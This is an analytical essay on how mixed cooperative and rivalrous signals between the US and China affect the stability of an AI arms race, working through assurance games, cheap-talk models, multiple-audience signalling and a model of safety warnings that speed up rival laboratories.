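# How mixed signals between rivalry and cooperation affect the stability of an AI arms race

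## What mixed signals are and what makes an AI race stable

On 16 November 2026 the US government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips (The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*, 2026). Three days later President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and spoke of a "very special relationship" with "my friend" (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

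Together, the rule and the remarks form a mixed signal, meaning a set of statements or acts by one side, some of which suggest rivalry and others cooperation. Such signals are common in the competition to build more capable AI, which politicians and journalists often call an arms race. A government that receives one might take the friendly part seriously, slow its own programme and look for a deal, or it might speed up because it concludes that the rival will never slow down.

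The two outcomes at stake are a verification agreement and safety corner-cutting. A verification agreement is a deal to limit AI development under which each party can detect whether the others comply. Safety corner-cutting means reducing tests, safeguards or safety research to develop or release AI sooner. States and companies have different powers over these outcomes. A company can quickly drop a test without asking anyone, while an agreement that binds rival countries needs their governments. So one outcome could change without the other. For example, conciliatory statements might keep diplomats negotiating while developers hurry to finish a system before any limit applies to them.

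### Five kinds of mixed signal

Some signals are mixed because statements change over time. A leader might promise in spring to win the race, then call in autumn for common rules, leaving listeners to work out whether the policy changed or only the leader's mood. Knowing the leader's habits can help. According to The Straits Times, Trump often makes or carries out punitive threats over technology before meetings with Beijing. A Chinese official who expects this may treat a new chip rule as an opening bid, while one new to the pattern would take it for settled policy.

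In other cases words contradict actions, as they did in November. Unlike a compliment to Xi, a chip rule withholds hardware from Chinese companies, whatever the rule's purpose. But an action can be as hard to interpret as a speech, because a hostile government and a merely nervous one may both restrict chips.

Officials can also send mixed signals by contradicting each other. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) described divisions within the administration over foreign sales of advanced chips. Reuters reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department, which issued the November rule, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Even if each official is sincere, Beijing still needs to know who will prevail.

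A government can also try to sound tough to voters and legislators while reassuring its rival, but each audience can usually hear what the other is told. The Commerce Department was under pressure at home over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Its rule was partly a show of toughness for critics in Washington, but it still denies Chinese companies the chips.

A single, deliberately vague phrase can signal both cooperation and rivalry. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, credits the two presidents with establishing a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" founded on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The phrase doesn't specify anything that either government must do or avoid. Such vagueness lets two governments reach an agreement before they settle the details,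 but it also lets each later accuse the other of breaking it.

The kinds of mixed signals overlap, and the November episode fits at least three of them. They are worth separating because they leave the rival unsure about different things (whether a policy will last, who decides it, whom a speech was for). Evidence that settles one doubt may not reduce another.

### Two meanings of stability

"Strategic stability" was an ambiguous term long before the Shenzhen meeting. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) sets out three uses identified by Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START nuclear arms talks with Russia. The broadest covers any security environment in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations. A narrower use is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons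 first or to build up a nuclear force. Xinhua's phrase is closest to the broadest use, which doesn't help in studying mixed signals. It treats good relations as stability, so a friendly summit produces stability by definition and its effect can't be tested.

In its narrowest use, stability covers two ideas. Crisis stability is a state in which neither side gains by attacking first. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how it fails, which opens with an analogy that Pollack retold in a 2017 talk on nuclear posture. A homeowner and a burglar meet with guns drawn. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each fears that the other will shoot out of fear. A temptation to shoot first that is too small to cause violence by itself grows as each imagines what the other is imagining. Arms race stability is a state in which neither side gains by speeding up its programme. It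 fails over years, through decisions about budgets and construction schedules, even when neither side is close to attacking.

Acton argues that the two are one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a nuclear first strike can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, move existing missiles within months, or build new ones over years. Nikita Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 was one of the slower responses, prompted partly by news that the United States had examined a first-strike plan. Acton therefore counts a build-up as arms race instability only when the fear of a nuclear first strike drives it.

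That restriction is too narrow for AI. Companies don't rush models to market out of fear of military attack, and governments want advanced AI for economic reasons as well as military ones. The wider definition, under which any gain from speeding up counts, fits better, but it includes motives that have little to do with the rival's intentions. A developer that hurries because its investors want revenue will do so regardless of what Xi and Trump say to each other, since signals can affect only the part of a race that comes from beliefs about the other side.

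Arms race stability is the main concern here, because verification agreements and corner-cutting both depend on whether the players want to go faster. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) links it to crisis stability. If the first artificial superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, that rival would have reason to attack the data centres and chip plants before the system was finished. On that view, an unstable race can turn into an unstable crisis. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, because advocates of racing assume it too.

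### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Whether a signal can change a rival's conduct depends first on what the rival wants. Suppose each side must choose to hold back or race without seeing the other's choice. A government might value joint restraint at 4, racing against a restrained rival at 3, joint racing at 2, and restraint alone at 0. These preferences make an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 5 instead, it would be the best result, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

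| One side's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (either game) | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. The payoff is 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. A government would therefore race whatever it believed about its rival, even if it were certain that the rival would hold back, so there is little point in reassuring it.

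In the assurance game, each side's best choice depends on what its rival will do. Joint restraint is stable in the arms race sense, because speeding up alone lowers a side's payoff from 4 to 3. Joint racing is also stable, because slowing down alone lowers a side's payoff from 2 to 0. Two governments with the same peaceful preferences can settle into either pattern, depending on what each expects the other to do. Signals matter much more in this game because they can change those expectations.

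How much confidence does restraint require? Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to p + 2. The two are equal when 3p = 2, and the general form of the calculation is

(2 − 0) / [(4 − 3) + (2 − 0)] = 2/3.

The numerator is what the government loses by holding back if the rival races. The denominator is that loss plus what the government loses by racing if the rival holds back. The result is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which holding back is worthwhile. If the government is 60% confident that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. At 70%, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it holds back.

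The same mixed signal can therefore be harmless in one relationship and decisive in another. A chip rule that lowers a rival's confidence from 90% to 75% does not change its choice, and neither does one that lowers it from 40% to 25%, because that rival was already racing. But a drop from 70% to 60% starts a race. Friendly words can likewise raise confidence a long way from a low base without changing what anyone does.

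The threshold depends on the payoffs. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) lists the changes that make cooperation more likely: larger gains when both sides hold back, a smaller loss from being the only one to hold back, smaller gains from exploiting the other side, a worse outcome when both race, and a stronger expectation on each side that the other will cooperate. With the numbers above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction listed lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

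Jervis put the most weight on the loss from holding back alone, and people with the same facts can disagree about its size. For example, opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead made catastrophe nearly certain. Verification can reduce this loss, because a government that catches cheating early spends less time holding back alone.

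Officials may also fail to consider joint restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and it recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and no signal from Russia could have made up for that omission.

### Which game is the AI race?

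Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. Winning is attractive on the assumption that superintelligence would bring overwhelming military power, but that power would also make winning dangerous. The winner might lose control of the system, provoke a war while building it, or see a handful of people use it to take power at home. If so, a state that is confident its rival will hold back would not want to build the system.

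The argument is good as far as it goes, but an assurance game can have almost any trust threshold. The payoffs in the paper's table (reading the column player's number first, which fits the paper's description) are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing against a restrained rival, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. The threshold is therefore 1/9, so even a deeply suspicious government would hold back. Elsewhere the paper describes hypothetical US officials who see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, and who regard the two disasters as equally bad. Those officials would build, and by the same reasoning they would hold back only if they were at least 90% sure of Chinese restraint.

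Both sets of numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real payoffs. Katzke and Futerman add that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer joint restraint. The type of game does stay the same, but each state needs to be more confident that its rival will hold back. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 3.9 instead of 3, the threshold in the earlier example would rise to about 95%, and few governments have ever been that sure of an adversary.

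Which game the players face depends mainly on how dangerous it is to win. Someone who expects advanced AI to be easy to control, and the prize to be large, will rank beating a restrained rival first and see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A company might rank it first even where its government would not, because the company keeps much of the profit from being early but shares the danger with everyone else. Signals can still be useful to such players if the contest repeats. Jervis points out that a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end works much like a stag hunt, because each side can respond tomorrow to what the other does today. This may describe AI developers fairly well, since they release models repeatedly, but it is less reassuring for a race that ends when somebody acquires a decisive military advantage.

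### Types and the cost of a signal

A player may also not know which game the other side is in. Theorists model this uncertainty with types, where a type is what a player privately is or wants. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses two types, following a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. A benign type has the preferences of the assurance game, and a hostile type has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Trust in this model is the probability that the other side is benign.

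The chance that a rival will hold back differs from p, the chance that it is benign, because a benign rival may still race if it distrusts the other government. Suppose Washington thinks it 80% likely that Beijing is benign, and 80% likely that a benign Beijing would expect enough American restraint to hold back. The chance of Chinese restraint is then 64%, just under the threshold of 2/3, even though each of the two probabilities is above it. So a government has to signal both what it wants and what it expects its rival to do. Jervis observed that merely voicing suspicion makes others more likely to defect, and a speech about the rival's treachery can have this effect even when nobody doubts the speaker's good intentions.

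Cheap talk is a message that takes no sacrifice to send and binds the sender to nothing. A hostile government can call Xi a friend as easily as a benign one can, though game theorists have found conditions under which even cheap talk is informative. A costly signal is an act or pledge that a side with hostile aims would have to give up too much to imitate, such as a cut in the forces it would need for an attack. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) showed that such signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy players will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. When Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on laboratory subjects, the signals worked in the direction he predicted, but low initial trust made reassurance harder. The players also cooperated less often than the model predicts, which may mean that people want a wider margin of safety than the model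 requires.

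## When words alone can change what a rival does

A false message can hurt its sender even if sending it carries no direct penalty, because the listener acts on it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that must place a new worker in either a demanding job or an easy one. The worker knows her own ability, but the company does not. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can take her word. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability even if she lacks it, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

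Rivals in an arms race fall between these two cases. Each would like to mislead the other a little, but its words can also provoke a reaction it doesn't want. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can back down, stand firm or respond in other ways, such as building arms, finding new allies or striking first. In these crises, an adversary's cheap talk can change what the state believes about the adversary's intentions.

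Talk may fail even when honesty is in the speaker's interest. If the company ignores whatever the worker says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she doesn't, the company is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Every game with cheap talk has a babbling equilibrium, so theory can show that words may inform a rival but not that they will. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd between people who share a language and have no motive to lie. It is less absurd between governments, since two that have spent years discounting each other's speeches could keep doing so after their interests have changed enough to make honest talk possible.

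### Why a vague message can be easier to believe

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the classic answer to how much a speaker can convey when it has some motive to exaggerate. In the standard worked example, the speaker knows a number t between 0 and 1, and the listener, who thinks all values equally likely, chooses an action. Suppose Beijing is the speaker, Washington is the listener, and t is how far Beijing is privately willing to slow its AI programme, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a complete halt). Washington wants to slow down by exactly t, but Beijing wants Washington to slow down by t + b, where b is Beijing's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what Washington does and what that side wants.

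Precise statements can't be believed here. If Washington took Beijing's figure at face value, Beijing would add b to it. If Washington subtracted b to correct for this, Beijing would add 2b. But if Washington recognises only two messages, "a little" and "a lot", and responds to each with the average of the values that message covers, Beijing can exaggerate only by a large step, which may push Washington's response further than Beijing wants.

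With b = 0.1, the line between the two messages falls at 0.3. Washington slows by 0.15 on hearing "a little" and by 0.65 on hearing "a lot". If Beijing's true figure is 0.2, it wants Washington to slow by 0.3. Washington slows by 0.15 too little if Beijing is honest and by 0.35 too much if it exaggerates, so Beijing is honest. If the true figure is exactly 0.3, Beijing wants Washington to slow by 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so the line falls there.

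The same condition gives the number of messages that can work. Beijing must be indifferent at every line between two messages, which makes each interval 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, then N intervals have a total width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, the most messages that Beijing can credibly use is the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

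For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so the maximum is two. For b = 0.25, it is already 1 with two messages, so nothing Beijing says carries information. For b = 0.01, the maximum is seven messages.

A vague message can therefore be the most informative one that a rival can believe. When b = 0.1, the two-message language cuts Washington's average squared error by 63% compared with hearing nothing. If Washington demanded an exact figure instead, it would have to disregard the answer, so negotiators who insist on precision too early may learn less.

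This argument doesn't apply to every vague phrase. "A lot" is informative only because Beijing would have said "a little" if it had been less willing. If both presidents would have endorsed "strategic stability" in Shenzhen whatever they planned to do, neither learned anything from the phrase. The argument also doesn't apply to a state that refuses inspections to keep its rival guessing, because that state is trying to hide information rather than convey as much as it credibly can.

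### Aumann's objection

Only the listener acts in Crawford and Sobel's model, but in an arms race the speaker acts too, and its message is often a promise about its own conduct. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such a promise can be uninformative even when both sides would gain by keeping it. A player wants its rival to disarm even when it secretly intends to arm. It will therefore promise restraint whatever it plans, and the rival can't infer its plan from the promise.

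The objection applies to the assurance game described earlier, in which joint restraint was worth 4, racing against a restrained rival 3, joint racing 2 and restraint alone 0. A government that is going to race gets 3 if its promise persuades the rival to hold back and 2 if it doesn't, so it has every reason to promise restraint. The objection fails only if a racing player gains nothing from the rival's restraint. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 2 instead of 3, a government planning to race would have no reason to make a false promise, and if it were worth 1, the government would lose by making one. It's hard to think of a government with either preference about AI, because a rival's restraint normally makes a race easier to win.

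Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but doubt the conclusion. They point out that a promise of restraint in this game is self-committing, meaning the speaker will want to keep it if the listener believes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise lacks even this property. So the dispute is about a speaker who hasn't yet decided, and who might hold back because it expects its promise to work.

Experiments mostly support Farrell and Rabin, though how strongly varies. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play games of this kind for money, with a new random pairing each round. In a version with the same trust threshold as the assurance game above (2/3), 21% of pairs reached the better outcome without messages, compared with 84% when one player first sent a written statement of intent. In a prisoner's dilemma, most senders also promised to cooperate, but only about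 one in ten of them kept the promise.

The timing of the message mattered. In a version with a higher threshold, 88% of pairs reached the better outcome when the sender wrote the message before choosing, compared with 38% when the sender had already chosen and 13% when there was no message. A government that promises restraint after paying for the data centres is closer to the sender who had already chosen, so its rival has more reason to be sceptical.

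A stricter test was less encouraging. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, gave students in Manchester two games with nearly identical payoffs and let both players announce their intentions. In one game, a player who took the safe option didn't care what the other did, so Aumann's objection didn't apply. Announcements raised the better outcome from 2% to 70%. In the other game, a safe player wanted the other to take the risk, and announcements raised the better outcome only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Charness later used the payoffs of this second game but let only one player send a message, and 84% of pairs reached the better outcome. Nobody has established the reason for the gap. Besides using one-way messages, Charness's experiment had different students, who wrote on paper rather than typing.

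### How a small fear becomes an arms race

Unlike the students in these experiments, governments don't know each other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that this uncertainty alone can start a race between two governments that would almost certainly both prefer restraint.

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons. If neither does, both get 0. A government that arms pays a cost c, which only it knows, and gains µ if the other has stayed unarmed. A government that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d, which is larger than any possible cost. If a government's c is below µ, it arms no matter what it expects its rival to do. Otherwise, it wants to do what its rival does.

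Let d be 10 and µ be 0.4, and let each government's cost be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 8. Only the 5% of governments with costs below 0.4 are certain to arm. But a 5% chance of facing one of them makes arming worthwhile for any government whose cost is below

0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88.

If 11% of governments arm, the risk of facing one persuades those with costs up to about 1.46 to arm too, which raises the share to 18%. The next two steps raise it to 27% and 37%, and after eight rounds of this reasoning every government arms. This happens because each government works out what the other must be thinking, without any time passing or anyone doing anything provocative. Cutting the share that always arms from one in twenty to one in a thousand adds rounds, but every government still ends up arming.

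Jervis blamed such spirals partly on leaders who do not understand them. These leaders understand perfectly and race anyway.

The result depends on how governments' costs are distributed. Let F(c) be the share of governments with a cost of c or less. Fear spreads to everyone if F(c) × d is at least c at every level of cost, a requirement Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. When it holds, however far the fear has spread, enough governments already plan to arm to frighten the next ones into arming. An even spread of costs satisfies it. If instead 5% of governments always arm and the rest all have costs above 2, a 5% risk persuades none of the rest to arm, so the fear doesn't spread. It also doesn't spread in a model with only benign and hostile types, because no governments fall in between.

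The chain of suspicion also requires that neither government know the other's preferences. If one side's preferences were public, the chain could not start, so one government might calm a race by being open about its own costs even if the other stayed secretive. The model also assumes that the two governments' costs are unrelated. That may fit AI poorly, because a discovery that makes systems cheaper to train can lower everyone's costs at once. However, Baliga and Sjöström cite later work suggesting that a shared shock would not restore restraint if enough private uncertainty remained.

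### How talk can break the chain

Letting the two governments exchange messages before they choose whether to arm can lower the probability of a race from one to almost zero. A scheme in which aggressive governments make hawkish statements and peaceful ones make dovish statements would fail, because aggressive governments would switch to dovish statements to avoid frightening the rival into arming.

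Baliga and Sjöström found a stranger arrangement in which messages do change what a rival does. They divide governments into three groups by their cost of arming. Very tough governments have the lowest costs and include all those that would arm regardless. Fairly tough governments have somewhat higher costs, and normal governments have the highest. When hostile types are rare, nearly all governments are normal. Very tough and normal governments send dovish messages, while fairly tough ones send hawkish messages.

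| Messages exchanged | What the governments do |
|---|---|
| Both dovish | Normal governments hold back and very tough ones arm |
| Both hawkish | Neither arms |
| One dovish, one hawkish | Both arm |

Each group has a reason to stick to its message. A very tough government plans to arm and wants an unarmed victim, so it sends a dovish message. A normal government sends the same message sincerely, accepting a small risk of betrayal to avoid most races. A fairly tough government can arm cheaply enough that it would rather do so than take that risk, so it sounds hawkish. It faces more races as a result, but it always knows what its rival will do. Two governments that both sound hawkish can both stay unarmed, since neither is the kind that arms regardless.

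Fairly tough governments send hawkish messages, which separates them from the governments that send dovish ones. Fear had spread through them from the very tough governments to the normal ones, so without them in the dovish group, a normal government that hears a dovish message can risk holding back. Aumann's argument is limited because, although every government wants its rival unarmed, governments differ in how much they will risk for this, which can lead them to send different messages.

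Talk cuts the chance of a race to "almost zero" only when very few governments would always arm. With the costs used above, the paper's equations imply that both sides hold back 44% of the time if 5% of governments would always arm, compared with never when they can't talk. The figure rises to 65% if 1% would always arm and to 86% if 0.1% would. Talk helps a lot in all three cases. The result also requires µ to be small, meaning that a government gains little by arming when its rival doesn't. That is a demanding assumption for anyone who expects advanced AI to bring a decisive advantage. The good equilibrium is also only one of several. In another, governments still race about half the time even when almost none are hostile, and in the babbling equilibrium they all race.

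In this model, a friendly statement proves little about a rival's intentions, because both the most peaceful and the most dangerous governments make such statements. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler as their example of an insincere dove. In 1935 Germany signed a naval agreement that limited its fleet to 35% of Britain's, with no intention of respecting it. Their example of a hawk open to a deal is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later reached arms control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the strategies but can't test the theory, because the economists classified the leaders after seeing how they acted.

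The model also suggests that mismatched messages are more dangerous than harsh ones. When both sides make hawkish statements, they show restraint, but when one statement is hawkish and the other dovish, they race. Both governments also arm after a message that is neither clearly hawkish nor clearly dovish, but Baliga and Sjöström chose that response to complete the equilibrium, so it isn't a finding about mixed signals.

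Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, analysed a similar problem under different assumptions and found that in many situations talking before acting does not enable countries to cooperate. Together, the two papers support the claim that cheap talk can stop a race driven by mutual fear if few governments are hostile, the gain from exploiting a rival is small, and both sides interpret the messages in the same way.

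### When a third party does the talking

So far each government has spoken with one voice, but in practice an opposition leader, an intelligence service or a hawkish adviser may also speak, and may want a conflict that the leadership does not. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström add such a speaker, a provocateur, to their earlier model. The provocateur belongs to country A, knows its leader's inclinations, and can only make a public statement. Everyone knows that the provocateur wants A to be aggressive and country B to be passive.

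Neither leader can ignore a statement from someone with such an obvious agenda, because its timing is informative. If A's leader is firmly aggressive or firmly peaceful, a provocation would only make B more hostile without changing A's conduct, so the provocateur keeps quiet. A provocation is useful only when A's leader is a wavering moderate who would arm out of fear but otherwise hold back. B's leader knows this, expects the frightened moderate to arm, and arms too. A's leader expects that response and does arm, so the fear is justified on both sides, although neither leader wanted this result.

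When no provocation comes, B's leader can infer that A's leader is not a wavering moderate. Many of the leaders who would have held back are wavering moderates, so B's leader becomes more suspicious than if the provocateur did not exist. The provocateur's presence therefore leaves both leaders worse off even when no provocation comes, just as it does when one comes.

Leaders could in principle agree to disregard the provocation, but an appeal for calm is cheap talk, and a leader who intends to attack would make the same appeal. Domestic politics can make things worse by rewarding leaders who respond harshly. Baliga and Sjöström point to Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he had failed to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis. If a harsh response makes leaders popular enough, and the distribution of costs meets further conditions, the escalation becomes the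 only equilibrium.

All this works only if aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive, as in the assurance game. In the model, this means that d is larger than µ. In other contests, each side becomes less willing to fight as the other becomes more willing. For example, a small country might abandon its AI programme once a larger country looked certain to win. A provocateur has no influence in such a contest, because any statement that made B more aggressive would make A's leader back down. Only a pacifist can manipulate it. By organising a peace rally in A, the pacifist signals that A will yield, which emboldens B and leaves A's leader with little choice but to yield.

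Provocations can also fail because the provocateur is badly informed. A provocateur who misjudges their own firmly peaceful leader may provoke the rival but not the leader, which leaves their own country exposed. Two provocateurs do not always do more harm than one, because each reveals something about their own leader, which can make the other country's leader harder to frighten.

One of Baliga and Sjöström's examples is India and Pakistan. In December 2001, militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to face it. On their account, such attacks were moderately good news about Pakistan's political leaders, because the ISI would have had no need to provoke anyone if it had thought those leaders were already set on fighting India over Kashmir. An angry speech by a hawkish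 official in Washington or Beijing may likewise be a sign that the official's leader is undecided, although the rival may still have good reason to prepare for the worst.

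## One message heard by a rival and by others

A leader's public attack on a rival also reaches voters, legislators, investors, allies and regulators, many of whom can reward or punish the speaker sooner than the rival can. The choice of enemy may also depend on who is listening. In 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, emailed Elon Musk to propose a Manhattan Project for AI. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the journalist Andrew Marantz described the email as a story of good guys against bad guys, with China as the bad guys in a national security setting and Google in a corporate one.

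Denouncing a rival can also tell voters whose side a politician is on. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (Foster, 2020) studies public acts that require no sacrifice and change nothing, such as symbolic executive orders. Its epigraph is Franklin Roosevelt's line "Judge me by the enemies I have made." A foreign government that understands that an insult is meant for voters will discount it. Extra listeners can therefore make a public statement less informative to a rival than a private one, but they can also make it more informative.

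### When a public promise is easier to believe

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two things is true and two audiences who don't. Each audience chooses between two responses and wants its response to fit the truth. The speaker cares about both responses, and the message itself doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

Suppose Washington privately plans either to restrain its AI programme or to race. Whatever its plan, it wants Beijing to expect restraint and hawkish voters at home to expect a race. The table shows how much Washington gains when an audience believes its true plan rather than the opposite. A negative number means Washington would rather deceive that audience.

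| Washington's plan | Gain if Beijing believes the truth | Gain if voters believe the truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Race | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Beijing learns nothing from a private promise of restraint, because Aumann's objection applies. Voters likewise learn nothing from tough talk addressed only to them. But a public statement reaches both audiences. If Washington is racing and publicly promises restraint, it gains 1 from Beijing and loses 2 with voters. If it is restrained and talks tough in public, it gains 1 with voters and loses 3 from Beijing. Either lie is a net loss, so Washington tells the truth and both audiences can believe it.

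Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Private talk with one audience can be honest only if neither of the numbers for that audience is negative. Public talk can be honest as long as neither total is negative, so a strong reason to be truthful with one audience can outweigh a weak temptation to deceive the other. Sometimes only one audience keeps the speaker honest. A company might be honest with investors but always want to scare off a potential competitor. The competitor can learn from the company's public statements if investors matter more to the company, but if the competitor matters more, neither audience can rely on them.

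By this reasoning, a friendly remark made publicly at a summit is better evidence of restraint than the same remark made in private, provided that the speaker needs the support of people who dislike it. Trump's praise of Xi in Shenzhen could reassure Beijing only to the extent that it risked losing him support among hawks at home, and voters may forgive a hawk for friendliness that they would punish in a dove. Beijing also has to know how much Trump cares about those hawks, and the model is built on the assumption that it does. This mechanism differs from audience costs, the penalty leaders face at home for breaking a public commitment, because here voters react to what they think the government plans before it has kept or broken any commitment.

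### When honest talk needs privacy

Suppose the question is whether Washington could accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. Negotiations go better if Beijing knows the answer, whether it is yes or no, but American voters dislike the idea of inspectors.

| Washington's position | Gain if Beijing believes the truth | Gain if voters believe the truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could accept inspectors | 2 | −3 | −1 |
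| Could not accept them | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In private, Washington has no reason to mislead Beijing. In public, a US government that could accept inspectors would say it couldn't, because admitting it would hurt the government more with voters than it would help with Beijing. A government that could not accept them would say the same, so Beijing learns nothing from a public refusal. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and give treaty negotiations and summit meetings as examples. They warn that if every negotiating statement were public, only "vacuous posturing" might remain.

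The two examples call for opposite interpretations of a government that sounds hostile in public and accommodating in private. On inspections, the private message deserves more weight, and the public refusal isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. On whether the government plans to race, its private reassurance deserves little weight. A rival therefore has to consider whom the government is tempted to deceive on each subject. A private channel also helps only while it stays private, because negotiators who expect a leak will speak as they would in front of voters.

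Even a leader who could speak credibly in public may prefer to be vague. In the restraint example, suppose that without any news Beijing assumes restraint and voters assume a race. A restrained government then gets 3 by saying nothing instead of 2 by speaking plainly, and a racing government gets 2 instead of 1. Phrases such as "strategic stability" may survive because each audience can hear in them what it already hoped. But if Beijing already expects a race, a restrained government gets nothing by staying vague and 2 by speaking plainly, so vagueness is least useful when trust is lowest.

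In the simplest model, with two possible truths, a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three types of speaker and found cases in which information flows in private but no public statement is credible. Governments have more than three possible positions, so private channels may be useful more often than the two-truth model suggests. In a laboratory test, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding an audience changes how a sender and a receiver communicate. As in experiments with one receiver, senders conveyed more information when the theory allowed honest talk than when it predicted only uninformative messages.

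### How a safety warning can speed up a rival

A laboratory that publishes proof of a danger can't lie about the danger, but its rival may still learn something the laboratory would rather hide. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models this problem. Laboratory A finds evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into software. It can stay silent or warn the public so that defenders can fix the weakness. Laboratory B then either keeps to its planned pace or chooses what Ding calls pursuit, bringing forward its next research push.

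The warning proves the danger, which makes rushing look riskier to B. It also suggests that A is ahead, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, and this makes catching up look more valuable. The outcome depends on the following quantities:

- q is the probability that A is advanced, given that it has found the danger.
- u is the trigger belief: B gains from pursuit only if it thinks the probability that A is advanced is at least u. A more frightening danger raises u.
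- K_H is A's loss from pursuit if it is advanced, and K_L is its loss if it isn't. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose.
- k is A's cost of preparing a warning, which includes checking the finding and removing details that attackers could use. It is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to C.
- b is A's gain from warning before these costs and losses, including the benefit of better defences and any outside reward.
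- x is the probability that B responds to a warning with pursuit.

An advanced laboratory warns if k is below b − K_H x, so a share (b − K_H x)/C of them warns. Among the other laboratories, the share is (b − K_L x)/C. Let q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_L = 1, K_H = 2, C = 5 and b = 1.4.

If B never pursued, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. B would then hear a warning, put the chance that A is advanced at 0.6, and want to pursue after all. If B always pursued, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 to gain 1.4, so it would stay silent. Every warning would come from a less advanced laboratory, and B would have nothing worth chasing. B must therefore pursue only some of the time. At x = 0.5, 8% of advanced laboratories warn and 18% of the others do, so B's belief after a warning is

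(0.6 × 0.08) / (0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.18) = 0.4.

That equals u, so B is indifferent between its two options and has no reason to change how often it pursues. In general, when q is above u, x is b/b† or 1, whichever is smaller, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 2 + 0.16/0.2 = 2.8.

Raising the reward for warning from 1.4 to 2.1 brings in more warnings, but each is also more likely to provoke B.

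| | b = 1.4 | b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 8% | 12% |
| Other laboratories that warn | 18% | 27% |
| B's belief that a laboratory that warns is advanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of pursuit after a warning | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Chance that a dangerous finding leads to a warning and then pursuit | 6% | 13.5% |

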